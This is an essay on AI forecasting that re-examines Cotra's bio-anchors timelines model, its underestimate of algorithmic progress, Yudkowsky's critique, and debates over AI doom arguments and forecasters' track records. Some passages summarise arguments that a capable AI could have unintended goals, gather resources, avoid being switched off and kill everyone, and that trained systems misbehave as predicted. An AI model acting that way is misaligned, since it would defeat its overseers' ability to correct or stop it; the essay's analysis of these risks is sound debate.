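In 2020, by Cotra's estimate, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. Training a system that needed 10³³ would therefore have cost $10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- The price of computation halves every two and a half years.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years.
- The largest project spends $1 billion on a training run in 2025, and this doubles every two years until it reaches about 1% of national output.

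The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own forecast was close, with a median of about 2050 and roughly a 15% chance by 2036. She warned that the draft might contain errors and asked readers not to share its main graphs on social media.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%, which roughly tripled the odds. She explained in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the main reason was a change in what the AI would have to do. She had been imagining a system that could do nearly all scientific work, but now thought that automating AI research would be enough, since the resulting AI could soon automate the rest. She had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. The Chinchilla result favored a later date, because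 it meant that a brain-sized network would need more data.

Cotra admitted that she had a motive to update too slowly, since a large change would make her earlier work look less reasonable. One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked what turned out to be the right question: whether she still assumed algorithms doubled in efficiency every two and a half years, when newer data suggested they doubled every year.

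### What was right and what was wrong

Alexander returned to Cotra's model in February 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the model's growth rates with estimates from Epoch AI. Alexander took the comparison from John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's figures in 2025 to update Tom Davidson's later extension of Cotra's model.

Cotra's forecast of spending on training runs was fairly accurate. She expected it to rise from the roughly $5 million that GPT-3 cost to $1 billion in 2025, or 2.9-fold a year, and according to Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* it actually grew about 2.5-fold a year. Her figure for the largest training run of 2030 comes to more than $5 billion, while the XPT forecasters, making their predictions two years after hers, guessed less than $200 million. She was also close on the price of computation. She expected a dollar to buy 32% more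 computation each year, and Crox puts the real figure at 35 to 60%.

Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimates that their efficiency tripled each year, a 200% increase. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, while tripling multiplies it by 3⁵, or 243. By 2025, then, algorithms were about 65 times as efficient as the model had assumed.

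The next table uses a simplified version of the model to show how the predicted date changes with the rate at which algorithms improve. Only that rate varies. The table keeps Cotra's original assumptions about price and spending, and uses a single figure for the training requirement. The middle column uses the rate from the study that Cotra started from.

| Operations needed with 2020 algorithms | 30% a year (Cotra) | 68% a year (her source) | 200% a year (Epoch AI) |
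|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2032 | 2030 | 2026 |
| 10³³ | 2040 | 2036 | 2030 |
| 10³⁶ | 2051 | 2042 | 2034 |

Cotra's full model, which gives each anchor a wide spread, has a median close to the bottom row. The top and bottom rows are 19 years apart at her rate of algorithmic progress, but only eight years apart at Epoch AI's. The choice of anchor therefore matters less the faster algorithms improve, though most of the argument about the report concerned the anchors.

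Alexander concludes that correcting this one number would have brought the forecast very close to what people expect now. He says that Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, but by Crox's own account, the new growth rates only moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, much as in the bottom row of the table. To get to 2030 or earlier, Crox also had to lower the training requirement from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³², based on a guess that the AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. So the error about algorithms explains much of the gap between Cotra's date and today's forecasts, but probably not all of it.

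### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much computation later image recognition networks needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

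Cotra then lowered this rate. She reasoned that image recognition was a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers could work on directly, whereas nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. She said there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would prefer to raise the rate instead.

The 65-fold error is the product of the errors at these two steps. Halving the compute needed every 16 months, as the study found, multiplies efficiency by about 13 in five years. Cotra's adjustment cut that to 3.7, a factor of 3.6. For language models, the study's rate was itself too low, by a factor of 18 over the five years, so it accounts for most of the error.

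Hernandez and Brown measured correctly, but they measured progress toward a fixed and fairly easy target, and Alexander points out that progress looks much slower on easy targets than on hard ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues offer a reason in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade and found that most helped only a little. The big exception was the transformer, which needed about 8 times less computation than the older word-by-word networks to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2017 gives about 77 times less, so an invention that helps mainly at large scale will hardly show up in a test that stops at the 2012 level of performance.

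The 200% figure is also uncertain. It is close to the efficiency growth of about 180% a year implied by the eight-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). One such estimate is that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that this total may be about ten times too high. If so, efficiency grew by closer to 100% a year, and Cotra's five-year error was about 9-fold instead of 65-fold.

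### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky attacked the report in a December 2021 essay titled "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works." His first example was Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010, and expected human-level AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but there was still no human-level AI by 2010.

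Yudkowsky thought the problem went deeper than Moravec's omission of the computation needed for training, which Cotra included. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy in such different ways. He argued that they use computation in different ways too, so the amount a brain uses is almost no help in estimating how much a machine would need.

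He also objected to treating better algorithms as steadily reducing the computation needed. He expected the builders of AGI to use a different method, not a more efficient version of the current one. He proposed checking Cotra's rate against the past. If better algorithms halve the computation needed only every two or three years, someone using only techniques from before the transformer should be able to match GPT-2 with about twice the computation, which he clearly thought was absurd.

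Finally, he cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasts of human-level AI always put it thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2052 was 32 years away when she made it in 2020. Yudkowsky believed that AI would come sooner, but he declined to name a year. He conceded only that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

Holden Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy that the model was meant to set a rough upper limit, since by the time a brute-force method becomes affordable, people will probably have used either that method or a cheaper one. He said he would take watts seriously too if AI had improved steadily as its power use rose, and if insect-like abilities had appeared at about an insect's power. He also thought Moravec's guess was rather good for 1988, when most people would have said AI was nowhere in sight. Matthew Barnett tested Platt's law by fitting a line to a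 collection of past forecasts and found a poor match, which improved only when he left out every prediction of a date after 2100.

Other replies collected by Astral Codex Ten were about algorithms. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computation to experiment with. Mark Xu added that old and new methods perform about equally well at small scales, and that the new ones win mainly because they keep improving at larger scales, where the old ones stall. Christiano used chess as an example, saying that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But he noted that the comparison changes if the target is the playing strength of 2015, because nobody could scale the old programs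 up that far.

### Did it fail in the way he said?

Yudkowsky was right about the direction, judging by current forecasts. His check against the past was also good. Gundlach and colleagues have since run a similar check and found that it took tens of times more computation, not twice as much. He had found a real fault in the input that contributed most to the forecast's error.

But Yudkowsky mostly expected the model to fail because a change of method would make its quantities irrelevant. This has not happened. Today's systems are still large neural networks trained in much the same way, and they have improved as their builders used more computation. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stall not far beyond GPT-3, but after GPT-4 came out he admitted that this guess was wrong. Alexander considers the reasoning models of 2024 a real change, but too small to be the one Yudkowsky predicted.

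Yudkowsky also made a weaker claim. He wrote that even a small change of method would ruin the calculation if it made costs fall by more than half every two years. His example was mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network runs at a time, though he doubted that they would go anywhere. Leading companies now use them, and costs did fall by more than half every two years. On this reading he was right, but his complaint is then that one of Cotra's numbers was too low, which can be corrected within her model.

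The method may sometimes work. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces it from Moravec through Kurzweil and Legg to Cotra, and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates could still prove right.

Yudkowsky's most basic claim, that the anchors mean nothing, remains untested, because nobody will know how much computation a transformative system needs until somebody builds one. Many forecasters now find the corrected model's dates plausible, but their agreement doesn't show that the dates are right. If progress stalls and transformative AI arrives in 2050, Cotra's median will look excellent, even though she was wrong about the rate of algorithmic progress and her anchors will have been much too low.

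### Learning from the parts

At least two other critics came close to identifying the real problem. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly a restatement of Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper computing, and added almost as an aside that its forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also criticized her use of single fixed values for important rates. Her estimates of the training requirement spanned seventeen orders of magnitude, but she allowed for no uncertainty in how fast algorithmic efficiency would grow. Partly as a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those typically forecast today.

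These critics could be specific because Cotra had published her inputs, along with a spreadsheet for changing them. Davidson could add the effect of AI speeding up its own development, and Crox could put in new growth rates, without starting again. Nobody can correct the AI Impacts survey's date of 2060 or Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" in this way, because neither was published with the inputs behind it.

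Publishing the inputs helps only if people test them separately. In 2022 Alexander changed several settings in the spreadsheet at once. He made algorithms improve faster, but hardware improve more slowly, and he cut the share of the economy that would be spent on training. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much, when in fact they had partly cancelled out. Changing only the rate for algorithms would have shown how much the forecast depended on it, four years before his review did. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that independent groups run such tests on influential models and keep comparing the models with events.

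The parts of the forecast may also depend on one another. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured improvement in algorithms comes from the transformer, whose benefits grow as companies spend more on computation. A slowdown in spending would then slow the gains from algorithms too, and a forecaster who lowered only the spending figure would still predict too early a date.

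## Deciding how much credit a right end point earns when the route was missed

Cotra published the steps of her forecast, so we can say which of them were wrong. Yudkowsky thinks the steps are often unpredictable, and that someone can misjudge them and still know where AI is heading. If so, his own mistakes about neural networks and computing power matter less than his critics think.

### Easy calls and hard calls

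Yudkowsky and Soares make this defence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they divide predictions into easy calls, such as that an ice cube will melt, and hard calls. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes their explanation that we can't calculate the exact path, "but we know where almost all paths lead". In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, they count when dangerous AI will arrive as a hard call and don't claim to know the date.

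Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. In some systems, almost every path from the present leads to the same kind of outcome.
2. People can predict such an outcome without knowing which path the system will take.
3. AI is such a system. Unless people stop, they will eventually build AI far more capable than themselves, whatever methods they try along the way.
4. Almost any such AI, if people build it with methods like today's, will have goals that lead it to kill everyone.
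5. So a forecaster can know that continued development ends in extinction, even after misjudging the methods, the order of abilities and the dates.

Some systems clearly do have end points that can be predicted without knowing the route, but it is hard to know whether AI is one of them. The ice cube illustrates the kind of evidence we would need. Melting a ten-gram cube in a large tub of water at 25°C takes about 3,340 joules of heat from the water. The water loses 3,340/298 units of entropy and the ice gains 3,340/273, a net gain of about 1 joule per kelvin. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10⁻²³) times the logarithm of the number of ways to arrange the molecules, so the melted arrangements outnumber the frozen ones by a factor of about e^(7 × 10²²). People have also confirmed the result by watching many ice cubes melt.

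Nobody can do a count like this for the paths AI development might take or the goals a superhuman AI might have, and nobody has watched other civilizations build one. Yudkowsky said in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a December 2008 post, that if he had seen the outcome on a hundred planets like ours, he would be talking about that instead. Quirk otherwise likes the book's ice cube passage but objects that it hints at the certainty of a natural law.

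The atomic bomb is a better comparison, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it too. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, one neutron becomes two, then four, and about 10²⁴ after eighty steps. But Szilard did not know which element would do this. According to Bain Capital Ventures' *The Most Valuable Takeaways for AI From the Manhattan Project*, none of his ideas worked, and the search looked like a dead end for several years. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to give up his patent. He didn't know that chemists in Berlin had just split uranium, which releases about 2.5 neutrons each time an atom splits. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* quotes the letter he prepared the following August for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt, which describes a chain reaction "in a large mass of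 uranium". Szilard still could not have said when a bomb would be ready.

Szilard was right about the end point and wrong about the route, as the defence requires. But before 1938 the outcome was hard to predict. A bomb required an element that released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, and Szilard himself had nearly given up. His prediction became safe only when somebody found the missing step. Forecasters who don't know the route can still be right, but they should usually be less confident.

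H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs even earlier, in a 1914 novel. In *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Wells had the general idea right but the details wrong, since his bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once. He was more wrong about how people would respond to the weapon. In the novel, atomic war persuades the world's leaders to form a single government.

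AI's progress since 2017 is good evidence that people can build very capable AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether such an AI would kill everyone, because that is a claim about the consequences of building it, like Wells's prediction of a world government.

### Forecasts that are hard to prove wrong

A forecast with no date or method is hard to refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say their work will destroy the world. But the criticism is fair about dates, because if everyone is still alive in 2040, Yudkowsky can say that nobody has built a superhuman AI yet.

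Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that not giving a date is honest. They note that Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Their claim is also conditional, so something could refute it. In the comments on the 2008 post, a user called Unknown predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 up front and pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if this happened. Unknown mailed the money. The bet was a good one for anyone who saw more than a 1% chance of collecting.

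The bet shows that the claim could in principle be refuted, but if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to learn the result. Even a good outcome might not settle it, because another commenter asked how Unknown would prove that the designers had ignored safety, and the leading AI companies now employ people to work on safety.

It would be more useful to know what the theory predicts along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can also say where to look for it next month. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead use a comparison with chess. They say that they could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but could easily predict that it would beat them. This is true, but we know it from a huge number of earlier games, under fixed rules, in which the program was certainly trying to win. The end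 is easier to predict than the middle in other cases too, such as many chemical reactions, but there people had also tested the theory many times.

An undated forecast can still earn some credit. Suppose that in 2008 a believer gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2100 and a skeptic gave 20%, each spread evenly over the remaining 92 years. If AGI arrives in 2030, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 to 1 in the believer's favor. But someone who had put 40% on the years 2025 to 2034, also spread evenly, would beat the believer by about 4 to 1. The believer would gain almost nothing over Hanson, who also thought machine intelligence would probably come this century.

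### Arguments written for another kind of machine

A wrong forecast of the route can also weaken the reasons for expecting the end point. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces the basic story of AI doom to writings mostly from 2005 to 2008, and finds the same story in roughly the first two-thirds of the book. At that time Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team's program that rewrites its own code and soon overtakes everyone. Garfinkel (2022) argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that a sudden takeoff was the central premise of the classic arguments, because authors often established it first and built the rest of the argument on it. If so, anyone who now expects a gradual takeoff has lost part of the original reason for expecting a catastrophe.

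The best reply is that the danger requires an AI that is much more capable than people and has goals they did not intend, whether or not anyone wrote its code by hand. The book argues that modern training makes such goals likely, because engineers adjust billions of numbers until the behavior looks right and can't read the AI's goals from the result. Yudkowsky was already worried about opaque neural networks in 2008, so he did not invent this argument later to defend his theory.

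How much of the old case survives depends on the premise:

- **One project leaps ahead within days or weeks.** Yudkowsky based this largely on the idea that a few insights and modest hardware would be enough. The evidence so far counts against it, though a leap could still come.
- **Programmers can't write down everything people value.** This mattered most when somebody had to put the goals into code. Language models learn a good deal about human values from text, so the remaining worry is whether they will act on it.
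- **Almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.** This doesn't depend on how people build the AI, but it assumes that the AI pursues its goals consistently. Yudkowsky supported that assumption with theorems about rational choice, and Garfinkel thinks later critics showed that they imply little about real AI systems.

Yudkowsky's errors about method therefore undermine only part of the case, but anyone who repeats the case today has to argue for that part again. The title of Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), seems a fairer description than "an easy call".

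### Kurzweil expected it too

If foreseeing very capable AI were enough to make someone a trustworthy guide to its dangers, we would also have to trust Ray Kurzweil about its benefits. Aaronson names Kurzweil as the notable example of the few people who predicted what happened. Aaronson had not taken him seriously because dates such as 2045 for the "Singularity", when machine intelligence transforms civilization, seemed too precise to come from a sound method.

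Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, described a similar conflict in a comment on Aaronson's post. He thought some of Kurzweil's predictions were wildly optimistic and based on little more than a habit of drawing exponential curves. But many earlier ones had come true, and Kurzweil's record was better than Norvig's own, so over time Norvig leaned toward trusting him. Norvig may have remembered the hits better than the misses. Volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged about half of those for 2009 to be right, and well under half of those for 2019.

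Suppose Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had each given a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2045. If it arrived by then, both would have predicted it equally well, so its arrival would not help us choose between Kurzweil's hopes and Yudkowsky's fears.

Defenders of the early safety researchers can answer that those researchers never claimed to be the only ones making the forecast. When people with opposite hopes make the same forecast, wishful thinking is a less likely explanation. This is a good argument for taking the forecast of capability seriously. But the forecasts were not independent, since Legg got his from Kurzweil's book. The argument also doesn't support the forecast of catastrophe, and the XPT found no link between how accurate forecasters were and how worried they were.

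### Garfinkel's case for deferring less

Most people can't check the technical arguments and have to decide whom to trust. Ben Garfinkel, the critic who collected Yudkowsky's early dates, thinks they should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. At the time, Yudkowsky was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, while Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage.

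Garfinkel's evidence goes beyond failed dates. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute announced a programming language called Flare and said it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, although Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had crucial gaps. Garfinkel also complains that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account. (The following year, Yudkowsky did admit his mistake about GPT-4.)

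Garfinkel considers his cherry-picking fair because Yudkowsky is already widely respected and often draws attention to his own successes. But he thought there was about an even chance he would want to correct something in the post, and he later accepted that he had done too little to weigh the failures against Yudkowsky's early insights.

Some readers objected to judging Yudkowsky by his track record. He has published his reasons at length and does not ask anyone to defer to him, so they thought critics should say where those reasons fail. That is the right standard for anyone who can apply it, because a mistake about nanotechnology in 1999 doesn't make a later argument about AI invalid. Shariatmadari (2025) writes in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that it is possible to be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". But someone with only ten hours to spend on an unfamiliar subject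 can't evaluate every argument. Garfinkel answered that non-experts will always rely partly on trust, so they should also know about track records.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims. He also pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and considered this better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since some people may have moved because of the deference that worries Garfinkel.

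Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but after correcting for this he would still give Yudkowsky's view a good deal of weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a project and everyone else gives them 10%. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the total weight, which yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. The project then looks twice as promising as it would without Yudkowsky's view, but Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely changes a decision about funding AI safety research.

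Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that some decisions are much more sensitive to the probability of AI doom. Preventing a pandemic from ending humanity matters only if AI doesn't end it first. Someone who puts AI doom at 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, should therefore value that work 5,000 times less than someone who says 50%. Someone who says 95% should still value it ten times less.

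Ngo and Shah are both right, but about different uses of a track record. Yudkowsky's next argument is worth reading because he took an important subject seriously before almost anyone else. But he has repeatedly been overconfident, so there is good reason not to adopt his probabilities. This matters to a donor who needs probabilities to choose between pandemics and AI.

### Aaronson's ignorance and Hanson's rule

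Aaronson would give forecasters less credit still, because even in hindsight he knows of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened. He says progress in deep learning has been almost entirely empirical, and nobody understands it well enough to say which abilities will emerge at which scale. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, recalled in a comment that researchers in 2010 thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that it suggested no method could produce such progress in the foreseeable future.

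But Aaronson doesn't think his ignorance excuses his forecast. In 2009 he said his uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive was "in the exponent". Taken literally, this might mean spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time, from one year to 10,000. The chance of it arriving within 21 years, by 2030, would then be log 21 / log 10,000, or 33%. If the range starts at ten years instead, the chance is 11%. Either figure would have justified some preparation. He now says that in practice he turned his ignorance into a guess that things would stay much the same.

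Yudkowsky used a similar method in 2008. He called his conclusion an "antiprediction", a statement that sounds like a bold forecast but only reflects how many possibilities there are, such as "You won't win the lottery". He argued that there is nothing special about human timescales, so an AI that improves itself on 2-gigahertz processors will probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps, which would take less than a week, or more than 10¹⁹, which would take more than a century.

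He admitted that this version was naive. Its weakness is that it measures time in powers of ten. On that scale, the gap between a week and a century is only about 6% of the range from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, but most large engineering projects take between a week and a century. Lottery tickets have equal chances because of how the draw works, and nobody has shown that each power of ten is equally likely. One commenter also complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that a sudden takeoff was possible while writing as though he had shown it was inevitable.

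Hanson's rule of relying on concepts that have already made successful predictions guards against this kind of reasoning. In *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that people trust untested concepts too much. He suggests checking such concepts against concrete examples and against related concepts that should give the same answer. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* sums up an early version of the rule as making sure concepts "pay their rent here, or at least nearby". Hanson preferred the economics of growth because, as he wrote in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions*, thousands of researchers had tested its concepts over decades.

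The rule can allow predictions of unprecedented events. It would have allowed Szilard's, because chemists already knew about chain reactions and he asked whether neutrons could sustain one. Belkin's recollection is a harder case for Hanson, because learning theory was also respected and widely tested, yet it suggested the wrong conclusion. A concept can work well in the cases where people have tried it and fail in new ones. Still, the rule held up fairly well in the 2008 debate.

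### Matching past successes to present claims

Hanson's rule about concepts can be adapted to people. A past success supports a present claim to the extent that the same reasoning produced both, and people who reject the present claim would have got the earlier question wrong.

| What someone got right | What it supports now | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI is coming, with no date or method | Reading the person's other unusual arguments carefully | Dates, methods and whether AI will be fatal |
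| Computing power will keep getting cheaper and will matter a great deal | Forecasts of how much computation companies will be able to afford | What the resulting systems will be able to do |
| The loss of a language model before its training | Forecasts of the loss of larger models of the same kind | Which abilities will appear |
| AI products and test scores over the next few years | Forecasts over similar periods | What happens once AI does most AI research |
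| The ways in which trained systems will misbehave | Warnings that stronger systems will misbehave in similar ways | Whether people will notice and fix it in time |

Kokotajlo was largely right in 2021 about chatbots, costs and reasoning models. This is a good reason to listen to his forecasts of what AI companies will release next year, but a weaker reason to accept his estimate of a more than 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. That estimate depends on how AI research goes once AI is doing it.

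The misbehavior row is the most favorable to the early safety researchers as a group. Amodei and colleagues illustrated a concept about danger with an imaginary cleaning robot, and language models later behaved as that concept described. Hanson's rule therefore counts in favor of some worries about AI.

Nobody has a track record of predicting whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, because nobody has built such an AI. This applies to the low estimates, such as Garfinkel's few percent and the less than 1% that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* attributes to Hanson, as much as to Yudkowsky's near certainty.
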